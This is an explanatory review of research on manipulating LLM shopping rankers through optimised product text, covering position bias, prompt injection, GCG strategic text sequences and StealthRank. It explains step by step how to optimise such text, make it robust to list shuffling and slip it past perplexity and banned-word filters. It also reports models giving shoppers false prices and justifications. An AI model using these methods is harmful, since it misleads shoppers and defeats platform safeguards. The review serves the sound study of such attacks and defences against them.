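# Optimised text that manipulates product rankings by language models, and how well it can be detected

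## How a language model ranks products, and who writes what it reads

Shopping assistants and AI search engines use a large language model (LLM) to answer shoppers' questions with product recommendations. An LLM, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned to generate text from a very large body of existing text. Before the model can recommend a coffee machine, the system around it has to supply descriptions of coffee machines, which the sellers usually write. A seller can therefore try to raise a product's ranking by changing its description. Some changes are ordinary marketing, such as adding a statistic or an expert's quotation. Others come from an automated search that alters the text repeatedly until the product rises, which can produce anything from gibberish to prose that a shopper would read without suspicion.

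The practice developed from search engine optimisation (SEO), in which site owners adjust keywords, wording, page structure and incoming links to raise a page in search results. In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for editing one's own content so that AI search engines show it or rank it more prominently. According to *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), such editing can affect a generated answer when the system retrieves content, ranks it, selects text for the model, and writes the answer. Most research on product rankings starts with a product that the system has already retrieved.

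Surveys disagree about how many people plan to shop with AI. Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% a year earlier (Sataua, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, 2026). A survey by the company Impact found that 69% of US consumers did plan to use it (EMARKETER, *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI*, 2026).

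Records of shoppers' behaviour point to fast growth in the use of AI tools for shopping. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday 2026, traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was 91% higher than a year before, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. The assistants may not have caused those purchases, since people who click through from a recommendation may already be close to buying. Adobe also counts only visits that begin with a click on a link, and most shoppers seem to take another route. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. After an answer that recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store carried no trace of the assistant's link. Yet when the assistant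 had named a specific product at a store, shoppers saw a product from their own answer on 44% of the days they opened product pages there, compared with 1.5% for products from a matched answer given to someone else. The study is observational, and Iannelli and Ai work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, but that gap is hard to explain by the general popularity of the products.

The top rank is worth more when the software also makes the choice. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) distinguish assistance from delegation. With assistance, an AI tool draws up a shortlist and the shopper picks from it, while with delegation the tool picks and the shopper only approves the purchase, so second place earns nothing. They also report that Amazon's Shop Direct programme alone covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, which gives a sense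 of how many sellers supply the text these tools read.

### From a query to a ranked answer

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) builds its experiments around a shopper's request for an affordable coffee machine. In the kind of system it simulates, a search component first retrieves relevant products from a catalogue or the web. The system then combines the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved product information and the shopper's request into a prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives. In the experiments, the product information described ten fictitious machines, each with a name, description, price, rating and a few other fields. The model, Meta's Llama-2, replied with a numbered list of recommendations, and the researchers ranked the products by the order in which their names first appeared. One machine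 almost never made the list, which is reasonable because it cost $199 and the shopper wanted something affordable.

An LLM ranker reads a query and a list of candidate items and returns the items in order of preference. The list is short because running an LLM over a whole catalogue would take too much computation. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used methods that need less computation for the first selection and gave the LLM 20 candidates. The LLM answers in ordinary text, so a program has to match its answer to the candidates. In about 3% of cases in that study, GPT-3.5 named an item that was not among them.

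The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. When the answer reaches "1.", each product's name has some probability of coming next. Every word in the prompt can shift those probabilities, including the words a seller wrote.

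There are three common ways to put candidates to an LLM ranker:

- **Pointwise** ranking scores each item by itself. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model*, for example, tested a version that asked whether a passage was relevant to the query and used the probability of the token "True" as the passage's score.
- **Pairwise** ranking shows the model two items at a time and asks which fits the query better. A sorting procedure or a tally of wins then produces the full order.
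- **Listwise** ranking puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks for the whole order at once, as in the coffee machine experiments.

Ranking ten candidates takes ten calls to the model with a pointwise method, 45 with a pairwise method that compares every pair, and one with a listwise method. Among methods that need no extra training, *SPD* (2026) rates pairwise ones as the most effective but also as requiring the most computation.

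In pointwise ranking, a seller who edits a product's description changes only that product's score. In listwise ranking, the description shares a prompt with those of rival products, so the edit can also change how the model processes the products listed after it.

### Why the order of the list matters

The candidates have no natural order, but a prompt has to list them in some order. To test whether that order affects the ranking, Hou and colleagues mixed one item that the user had actually chosen with 19 random ones and varied its position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 ranked the chosen item markedly lower when it appeared near the end. This effect of list position on ranking is called position bias.

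Later models also show position bias, though its form varies. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) presented Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight products in two rows of four, shuffling the positions. All three models chose from the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two closely matched products. GPT-4o chose the first one in 56.3% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%.

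This happens partly because of how the models process text. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) identifies two mechanisms. The model works from left to right, so it can use earlier products when processing later ones, but not the reverse. It also encodes the distance between pieces of text, and reordering the list changes each product's distance from the shopper's request. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that left-to-right processing favours early positions, and that the effect grows with the number of layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes other influences and often finds a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end of a text count for more than the middle.

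Bito and colleagues also measured how unstable the rankings are. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, lists of 25 films in different orders and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Without extra training, the model scored 0.54. If there are no ties, that means about 23% of film pairs swapped places only because the list order changed. Training the model for ranking raised tau to 0.89. Preventing the model from using information about the other films when it processed each one, and giving all the films the same position, raised it to 0.99, with a small loss of accuracy.

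An easier remedy is to shuffle the candidates, rank them several times and combine the results. Hou and colleagues improved accuracy this way with only three rounds. Experiments on manipulation need the same precaution, because a product can climb a few places by chance when the order changes. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare 15 ways of editing product text in their benchmark, *GEO-BENCH*. They rank every list in ten random orders, the same ten before and after the edit, and take the product's median rank. Shuffling matters here because their main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, nearly always took the first of two options in the study by Buecheler and colleagues.

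### What a seller can change, and what an attacker can see

In the usual set-up, a seller controls one product description. Nimase and colleagues let each method change only the text of the target item, the product the seller wants to raise, by adding words at the end or rewriting the description. The shopper writes the query, competitors write the other descriptions, and the platform sets the instructions and the order of the list. *GuardAgent* (2026), a study of defences for recommendation systems, likewise assumes that merchants can change their own items' text and see only the public recommendations.

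The seller's knowledge of the ranker varies much more. The fullest access is to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model computes its output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the model privately. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack.

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients. The attacker first chooses a quantity to reduce, called the loss. Kumar and Lakkaraju used a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its list with the target item. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each number representing the input moved slightly. Tokens can only be replaced whole, so the attacker uses the gradient to pick promising replacements and then tries them. Repeating this over hundreds of steps produces what Kumar and Lakkaraju call a strategic text sequence.

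An attacker without the model's weights may still be able to query it. A seller can submit a product list, see where the target item ranks, change the text and try again, and this works with any model that accepts requests. A seller with no access to the ranker can only write a description that ought to do well, or ask another LLM to write one. Both are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees at most the model's outputs.

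Someone who has downloaded a model's weights still has to guess the platform's ranking prompt, whereas someone who queries the live system sees the effect of the real prompt in every reply. Testing a text under a ranking prompt it was not optimised for is called prompt transfer. For a white-box attack, this test is harder and more realistic than one that reuses the prompt used for optimisation.

### Perplexity

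Token-by-token optimisation often produces text that no person would write, and perplexity is the standard way to put a number on that. It measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a phrase of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. Now replace the last two tokens with odd ones whose probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001. The product falls to 0.00000001 and the perplexity rises to 100.

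Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few odd tokens raise it less in a longer text. If the same two odd tokens replace two in a 100-token description that otherwise has a perplexity of 3.2, its perplexity rises only to about 3.6. Honest text can also have high perplexity, for example if it is full of part numbers. Nimase and colleagues allow for this by dividing the perplexity of the edited description by that of the original, but a platform can do this only if it has an earlier version to compare. Fluent persuasive writing has low perplexity even when it is meant to manipulate rankings.

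### Influence with and without instructions

The best-known way to steer a model through a document is indirect prompt injection, which places an instruction in material the model will later retrieve, so that the model follows it as if it came from the user or operator. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. The attack is possible because trusted instructions and untrusted documents reach the model as one stream of text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV in white letters on a white background. The search stage must also retrieve the text, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that many demonstrations had assumed it would.

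A seller can shift a ranking without giving the model instructions. Buecheler and colleagues compared pairs of headphones with matching prices, ratings and specifications, after adding one sentence to the description of one pair. When the sentence presented the product as a best-seller with more than 10,000 customers, GPT-4o chose it in all 144 trials at equal prices, and still chose it more often than not until it cost about 13% more than the other pair. For Claude Sonnet, that premium was only 1.8%. The sentence was an ordinary sales claim, which the experiment treated as true. Allouah and colleagues let an AI agent rewrite product descriptions using sales data on competitors, and a single round of edits significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

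These results arise because the probabilities a model uses to generate an answer depend on the entire prompt. Sales claims and strings of tokens with no readable meaning change those probabilities just as commands do, though not always as much. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI system will therefore miss much ranking manipulation. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares one set of pages that promotes a product with an authoritative tone, statistics and expert quotations with a second set that is identical except for a closing sentence asking AI assistants to put the product at the top.

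### Measuring a change in rank

To compare methods across lists of different lengths, Nimase and colleagues use normalised rank gain (NRG):

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

r_b is the target item's rank before the edit, r_a is its rank afterwards, and L is the number of items. Rank 1 is the best. A product that moves from eighth to third in a list of ten has gained five places out of a possible nine, so its NRG is 5/9, or 0.56. A product that does not move scores 0, and one that falls gets a negative score. If the model leaves the product out of its answer, the benchmark records a rank of L + 1 and limits the score to between -1 and 1.

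A product's starting position limits the NRG it can achieve. In a ten-item list, a product that starts second can score at most 1/9, or 0.11, while a rise from ninth to fourth scores 0.56, even though reaching first place may be worth far more to the seller. An average NRG of 0.10 over many ten-item lists is a mean gain of about nine-tenths of a place, which could come from small gains across all the lists or from a few products that rose to the top.

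## Text sequences optimised with the model's gradients

Kumar and Lakkaraju adapted an algorithm that other researchers had built to make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse, and used it to find strategic text sequences (STS) that would raise a product's ranking.

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, had already used gradients to manipulate search rankings. They attacked rankers built on BERT, an older language model. These rankers give each document a relevance score instead of writing an answer. On one dataset of short passages, three well-chosen tokens at the start of an irrelevant passage were enough, on average, to lift it from the bottom half of a list of 100 into the top three. About half of the tokens that raised documents came from the query. Words about natural disasters also raised documents for many different queries, and Wang and colleagues could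 not say why.

An attacker can search for tokens that raise a BERT ranker's score, but the model in the coffee machine experiments produces a written answer rather than a score. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore had to express "this product comes first" as a number they could compute from the model's token probabilities.

### The loss

They chose the string "1. [Target Product Name]", which is how the list would open if the target item came first. The search tries to make this string as probable as possible. Write the tokens of the string as $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ and the whole prompt, with the sequence $s$ in its place, as $x(s)$. The loss is the cross-entropy

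$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \ln p\big(y_i \mid x(s),\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}\big)$$

Each term is smaller when the model assigns a higher probability to the next token of the string. A loss of 0 would mean that the model assigned the whole string a probability of 1.

Suppose the string has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The chance that the model writes all three is 0.09, and the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. If a change to the seller's text raises the middle probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of the whole string rises to 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.02. Raising the last probability from 0.9 to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.11. The search can therefore lower the loss most by raising the probability of the least likely token. With product names, that is probably the first token or two, because after "ColdBrew" the rest of the name is easy to predict.

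Perplexity uses the same kind of sum as this loss, but a perplexity filter scores the seller's text, while the loss scores the model's answer. A sequence can therefore be extremely improbable as writing and still make the target answer very probable.

The loss covers only the first of the list's ten places. Targeting the start of an answer comes from earlier work on chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that a model made to produce the first few words of a compliant answer usually went on to write the rest. Short targets are also much easier to produce. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the same algorithm to make models reproduce a given sentence word for word. For sentences of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with Llama-2-7B, two small models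 with public weights. For sentences of more than 22 tokens, success fell below 20% for Vicuna and 10% for Llama-2. They suggest that the optimised text mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer, since each later token depends more on what the model has just written.

A product name is a nearly ideal target for an attacker because it is short, it already appears in the prompt, and the operator's instructions ask for a numbered list anyway. The model also did not have to produce the target string at the exact position the loss specified. In Kumar and Lakkaraju's example answer, Llama-2 opens with a friendly sentence about helping the shopper, then gives a list that puts the target item first.

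### The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For a sequence of 20 tokens, there are therefore 640,000 ways to change just one of them, and finding out exactly how a change affects the loss means running the model. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) algorithm, which Zou and colleagues introduced, uses gradients to decide which changes are worth trying. It works as follows:

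1. Fill the sequence with dummy tokens. Kumar and Lakkaraju used asterisks.
2. Run the model on the full prompt and compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the sequence.
3. For each position, make a shortlist of the *k* tokens that the gradient suggests would lower the loss most.
4. Draw a random batch of candidates from these shortlists. Each candidate is the current sequence with one token swapped.
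5. Run the model on every candidate, compute its actual loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of iterations.

Step 2 needs a workaround because tokens can only be replaced whole, and *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, describes it clearly. A model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a row of numbers. Looking up row 500 gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single 1 in place 500. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Each number estimates how the loss would change with a little more of that token in that position.

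The estimate is often wrong because swapping a token is a large change and the gradient is accurate only for small ones. Suppose the current loss is 2.41, as in the example above. The gradient might predict a fall of 0.9 for one candidate whose actual loss is slightly higher than 2.41, and a fall of 0.4 for another whose actual loss is 1.02. GCG would keep the second because it ranks the candidates in the batch by actual loss, so the gradient only has to be good enough to put some useful tokens on the shortlist.

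GCG is close to AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm that picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. GCG instead draws its candidates from all positions at once. When Zou and colleagues tried to make a model write 100 specified strings exactly, GCG succeeded with 88% of them and AutoPrompt with 25%.

Step 5 takes most of the computation. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which is about reconstructing a prompt from a model's output, ran GCG for 700 iterations with 700 candidates each, so one search took about 490,700 runs of the model. Kumar and Lakkaraju used data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. A seller would run the search once per sequence, and could then leave the sequence on the product page for as long as it kept working.

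### Why the result is gibberish

The loss does not reward readable text, and GCG produces unreadable sequences that mix word fragments, punctuation, bits of code and words from several languages. Cherepanova and Zou found that strings made this way have about the same perplexity as random tokens.

Llama-2 usually responds to a string of random tokens by saying that it makes no sense, but the optimised strings led it to write specific, coherent sentences, often more reliably than a plain request to repeat the target sentence. For sentences from Wikipedia, the average loss per token on Llama-2-7B was 0.60 after a successful optimised string and 1.9 after the plain request, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.15 per token. On Vicuna, which has had more training on conversations with users, the plain request worked better for most of the datasets.

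The strings seem to work partly by association. Strings optimised to target Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although the sentences never did. On average, about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, but strings that shared more tokens with it were not significantly more successful. Most of the effect therefore comes from combinations of tokens that mean nothing to a reader, and no one has yet fully explained why a particular combination works.

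A shopper who opened the product page would see that something was wrong with it, but one who read only the assistant's answer would not. *Led to Mislead* (2026) notes that the short triggers earlier researchers used against search rankers can also look out of place to an attentive reader, and that automatic filters may catch them.

### The coffee machine experiment

Kumar and Lakkaraju tested the method on two of their ten fictitious machines. They placed the sequence in one field of the target item's entry, left the other nine entries unchanged, and ran GCG for 2,000 iterations against Llama-2. They then generated 200 answers with the finished sequence and 200 without it, because the model's answers vary between runs.

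The first target was the ColdBrew Master, the $199 machine that Llama-2 almost never listed. It rose from unlisted to first place within 100 iterations, and it ranked first in most of the 200 evaluations.

The printed answer ranks the ColdBrew Master above a $59 machine and omits a $29 French press from the same catalogue. Its closing sentence describes the ColdBrew Master as relatively inexpensive. The sequence had been optimised only to put the product's name at the top of the list, but the model also wrote this false justification for the ranking. A shopper who trusted the assistant to compare prices would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

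A shopper who wants a cheap machine may still not buy one for $199, wherever it ranks. Kumar and Lakkaraju raise this objection themselves and ran the second test to address it, using the QuickBrew Express, which cost $89. Without the optimised sequence, it usually ranked second and never first. During the search, its rank got worse for a few iterations before it improved. This can happen because GCG, as Zou and colleagues describe it, always accepts the best candidate in the batch, even when that candidate is worse than the current sequence. The machine reached first place within 1,000 iterations and stayed there for the rest of the search. In the 200 evaluations, the sequence greatly raised the machine's chance of ranking first.

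### What happens when the list order changes

All these results came from prompts that listed the ten products in the same order throughout the search and evaluation. A real system might list them differently for each shopper. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore repeated the 200 evaluations with a random order each time, and compared the target item's rank with and without the sequence in that order.

The advantage shrank sharply. With the sequence, the ColdBrew Master ranked higher in about 40% of the evaluations, the same in about 60%, and lower in very few. For the QuickBrew Express, the sequence lowered the rank about as often as it raised it, so it gave the seller no net advantage.

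The difference between the two machines may be due more to their starting positions than to the quality of their sequences. If the model almost never lists a machine, a failed sequence can't lower its position much. A machine that usually comes second can rise by only one place but fall by many. The comparison also counts only the direction of a change, so moving from unlisted to sixth counted as an advantage for the ColdBrew Master, just as moving to first did.

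One reason to expect a sequence to fail when the products are listed in a different order is position bias, which can easily matter as much as the sequence. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), changing only the list position of films that were not relevant to the user shifted their average rank by up to 3.09 places. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) also reports position bias in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

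The other reason is overfitting. During the search, GCG accepts a token because it lowers the loss in one exact prompt. The token may do so because of a coincidence, such as which machine's entry comes just before the sequence or how far the sequence is from the shopper's request. Over 2,000 iterations the sequence can accumulate many such tokens, and reordering the entries removes the conditions they depended on.

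Kumar and Lakkaraju's remedy was to shuffle the product list at every iteration of the search. With $\pi$ for the order of the list, the goal changes from a low loss in one order to a low average loss over all of them:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}(s, \pi)\big]$$

The table below gives made-up losses for two sequences under three orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
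|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Sequence B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A search that uses only order 1 will choose sequence A over sequence B, because A gives the target string a probability of 0.67 in that order. In order 3, A gives it a probability of 0.05, while B gives it a probability of roughly a third in every order.

Ten products have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the search cannot compute the true average. Instead, it samples one order per iteration. A token that helps only in a particular order may enter the sequence when that order is sampled, but in later iterations it will tend to raise the loss, and swaps that remove it will score well. Tokens that help in most orders tend to stay in the sequence. Shuffling adds almost no computation, since each candidate still needs only one run of the model. Zou and colleagues similarly looked for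 one string that would work with many different requests, but they added up the losses over several prompts at every step, which takes more computation.

The principle predates both papers and comes from work on images. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017) wanted to make objects that an image classifier would mislabel from any angle. They averaged their objective over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern on its shell. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

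With shuffling, the sequence also raised the rank of both coffee machines much more often than before. It almost never lowered the rank of the ColdBrew Master, and it lowered that of the QuickBrew Express far less often than before. Randomising the product order therefore gives an operator some protection against a careless attacker, but little against one who expects it. A ranker whose output did not depend on order would give no such protection, because a sequence that worked in one order would work in every other.

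A sequence is robust only to the changes made during the search. Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products but kept the operator's instructions, the shopper's request and the nine rival products the same. An attacker could in principle vary these too, but the sequence might then need more tokens or a longer search, since Athalye and colleagues found that an image generally needs a larger alteration to survive a wider range of conditions. Shuffling the products does not seem to make a sequence work under a new prompt. Nimase and colleagues optimised sequences for Llama-3.1-8B with shuffled lists, in a shorter search of 500 steps, and the average gain under a different ranking prompt was only 0.013 NRG.

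Small changes to the sequence can also break it. Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token in strings that had worked, and more than 70% of them stopped working. Removing the punctuation from strings for Llama-2 disabled 97% of them. Their test required the model to reproduce a whole sentence exactly, so a sequence that only has to move one product name higher might withstand more changes. But shopping platforms often shorten descriptions or remove unusual characters for reasons unrelated to security, and Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test whether their sequences would still work after such edits.

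### What the experiment left open

The experiment was a small demonstration with one model, one shopper's request and one invented catalogue. The 200 evaluations show how reliably a particular sequence works once the search has found it. They provide little evidence of how often the search would find a good sequence for other products, because there were only two target items. Real catalogues also contain longer descriptions, customer reviews and well-known brands, any of which could make a ranking harder to change. Only one product carried a sequence at a time, but if several sellers used the method at once, at most one of them could come first.

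Kumar and Lakkaraju also state that they assumed the search component had already retrieved the target item. A gibberish sequence might make a product page less likely to be retrieved.

To attack a closed model, whose weights are secret, the attacker would have to optimise a sequence on an open model and hope that it transfers. Kumar and Lakkaraju point out that GCG strings transferred to GPT-4 in the earlier work on chatbots. In that work, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude. They also optimised their strings on several models and many requests at once, and for a different purpose. The code that Kumar and Lakkaraju released has an option to optimise a sequence on Llama and Vicuna and test it on GPT-3.5, but their paper contains no results from it.

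Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test whether a perplexity filter or a person reading the product pages would detect the sequences. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) later measured average perplexities between about 1,700 and 196,000 for sequences of this kind, depending on the model and the products. They also built a method that keeps the same target string but rewards fluent text as well.

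## Optimised text that also reads naturally

Perplexity filters can easily catch the gibberish that GCG produces. Few genuine product descriptions have a perplexity in the thousands, so a platform could set its limit well above the perplexity of ordinary prose and still flag almost every GCG sequence. Nimase and colleagues note that researchers designed perplexity filters for strings of this kind. A seller could instead write the model a plain command, which has a low perplexity, but a keyword filter can easily spot a phrase such as "must recommend".

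Later methods aim for a high rank along with other goals, including text that reads naturally. Tang and colleagues' StealthRank, a white-box attack, adjusts every token of the added text at once. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rank Anything First (RAF), also a white-box attack, which writes the text one token at a time from left to right.

### StealthRank's three goals

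Tang and colleagues call added text stealthy if it is grammatical, fits the description around it and avoids open promotion such as "top pick". They turn these aims into an energy, a number that the search tries to lower, just as GCG lowers a loss. One of the energy's three parts, the rank energy $E_{\text{rank}}$, is the same loss used in the coffee machine experiment.

The fluency energy compares two sets of probabilities at each position $i$. One is the language model's prediction of the next token from the text so far, $p$. The other is the set of probabilities that the search currently gives to the tokens at that position, $q_i$. With $y$ for the added text,

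$$E_{\text{flu}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<i})\,\ln q_i(v)$$

In a vocabulary of only two tokens, the model might give one token a probability of 0.9. The position then adds 0.33 to the energy if the search also gives that token 0.9, and 2.08 if the search gives it 0.1.

The banned-word energy depends on how much the text overlaps with a list $W$ of seven words (including "first", "top" and "recommend") and 22 phrases (such as "top choice" and "pin to the top").

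$$E_{\text{ban}} = -\,\text{match}(y, W)$$

The search lowers a weighted sum, with weights that Tang and colleagues chose by trying many combinations:

$$E = 50\,E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{flu}} + 5\,E_{\text{ban}}$$

With these weights, a fall of 0.1 in the rank energy makes up for a rise of 5 in the fluency energy.

As printed, the banned-word formula rewards banned words, which is the opposite of what Tang and colleagues describe. More banned words produce a larger match, which lowers the energy that the search minimises. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), whose method StealthRank adapts, uses the same expression with the same minus sign to make a text include required keywords. In StealthRank's experiments, however, the full objective produced far fewer banned words than the rank energy alone. The minus sign is therefore probably a misprint, or else the matching function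 in the code already returns a negative number.

### Noisy steps on token scores

GCG has to swap whole tokens and check each swap. Qin and colleagues avoid this by adjusting scores instead. Each position in the text has one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 30-token insertion becomes 30 lists of about 128,000 scores, all of which can change by small amounts.

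The search then repeats one update, known as Langevin dynamics:

$$\tilde{y}^{(n+1)} = \tilde{y}^{(n)} - \eta\,\nabla E\big(\tilde{y}^{(n)}\big) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the whole set of scores, $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random noise. If a token has a score of 2.0 and a gradient of 4, raising its score would raise the energy. With StealthRank's step size of 0.03, the gradient lowers the score by 0.12, to 1.88. Early in the search the noise has a scale of 1, so a random 0.9 could easily raise the score to 2.78. From iteration 1,500 the scale is 0.01, and the gradient determines almost all of the change. The early noise lets the search leave a poor solution that small downhill steps would never escape.

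Tang and colleagues say a random start would work, but they get better early candidates by giving the model the product description and asking it to write a prompt that would rank the product first. They take the initial scores from the model's reply. In some of the published examples, parts of that request remain in the finished text.

After 2,000 iterations, the scores have to be converted into words. Qin and colleagues found that simply picking the highest-scoring token at each position can produce clumsy text, so they took a language model's most likely next tokens and chose the highest-scoring one from that shortlist. Nimase and colleagues ran StealthRank with a top-k setting of 10, which is probably the length of this shortlist.

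This last step can lose much of what the search gained. Suppose one position ends with 60% of its probability on "compact" and 40% on "sleek". The search computed the energy for a blend of the two, but the product page will contain only "compact". The search never checked how well that word works with the words around it.

### StealthRank's own results

Tang and colleagues used Kumar and Lakkaraju's catalogues of coffee machines, books and cameras, with ten products in each. ChatGPT first turned each entry into a paragraph of about 60 to 70 tokens. Each product was the target item once. The target item was last in the list during the search and in a random position for the results below.

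They compared StealthRank with STS and with a tree search, in which one LLM proposes texts and the ranker's replies determine which to develop further. The table shows their results averaged over the three catalogues. The last three columns give the share of final texts that contained a banned word or phrase.

| Ranker | StealthRank: rank | STS: rank | Tree search: rank | StealthRank: banned words | STS: banned words | Tree search: banned words |
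|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 43% | 3% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 13% | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 10% | 30% | 63% |

If a ranker lists all ten products and each is the target in turn, the average rank without any edit is 5.5. StealthRank beat STS on all four models, but it clearly beat the tree search on only two. On nine other kinds of product, from dishwashers to tents, StealthRank's average rank with Llama-3.1-8B was between 1.0 and 2.0, but with Vicuna-7B the tree search did better on four of the nine. These extra results need some caution because, for both rival methods, the perplexities reported for laptops are identical to those for cameras on all four models, which looks like a copying error.

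Both competing methods were also tested at a disadvantage. The STS search tried only 20 candidates per step, which is a small batch for GCG. The tree search relies on long, strict instructions that models of this size often failed to follow, so Tang and colleagues repeated it until the output had a valid format. They say it suits larger models better.

The methods rank in a different order on perplexity. The tree search averaged between 14 and 35, depending on the model, and StealthRank between 51 and 110, both far below the STS sequences. STS does well on banned words simply because gibberish rarely contains English phrases.

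Text with a perplexity of 51 to 110 may get past a lenient filter but can still read badly. One published StealthRank example advertises a $129 coffee maker in broken English, calls it more budget-efficient and ends with fragments of an instruction about ranking. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the machine first in a list it described as sorted from cheapest to most expensive. The prices it gave did rise in that order, but only because three of them were wrong. A $29 French press was listed at $149, and machines that cost $59 and $89 were listed at $169 and $159. In another example, the added text described an espresso machine as having a 15-bar pump, which its original description did not mention, and DeepSeek-7B repeated the claim to the shopper.

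Tang and colleagues also asked people to compare StealthRank's texts with STS sequences for nine products. Across 183 judgements, people strongly favoured StealthRank's texts as more fluent and persuasive, and found them less manipulative. The STS sequences are strings of random-looking tokens, so any sentence would probably have done well against them.

### What each goal costs

Tang and colleagues reran StealthRank on the ten coffee machines, varying the weights of the three energies to separate their effects. The ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, and the target item stayed at the end of the list.

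| Setting | Average rank | Perplexity | Banned words among successful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Rank energy only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
| High weight on avoiding banned words | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |
| High weight on fluency | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |

The high-fluency setting ranked best, though its lead over the full objective amounts to one product finishing one place higher. It also used banned words in 88% of its successful texts. That makes sense, because a language model continuing a sales description will readily call the product a top choice, and such words also help the product rank higher. Forbidding these words pushes the search towards less likely ones, and perplexity nearly doubled in the setting that gave the most weight to avoiding them.

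Making the text fluent did not worsen its rank here. The texts optimised for rank alone had a lower perplexity than those from the full objective, so removing the fluency energy did not make the text less fluent. This is probably because the final decoding step picks from tokens that are already likely under a language model, regardless of the energy terms used earlier.

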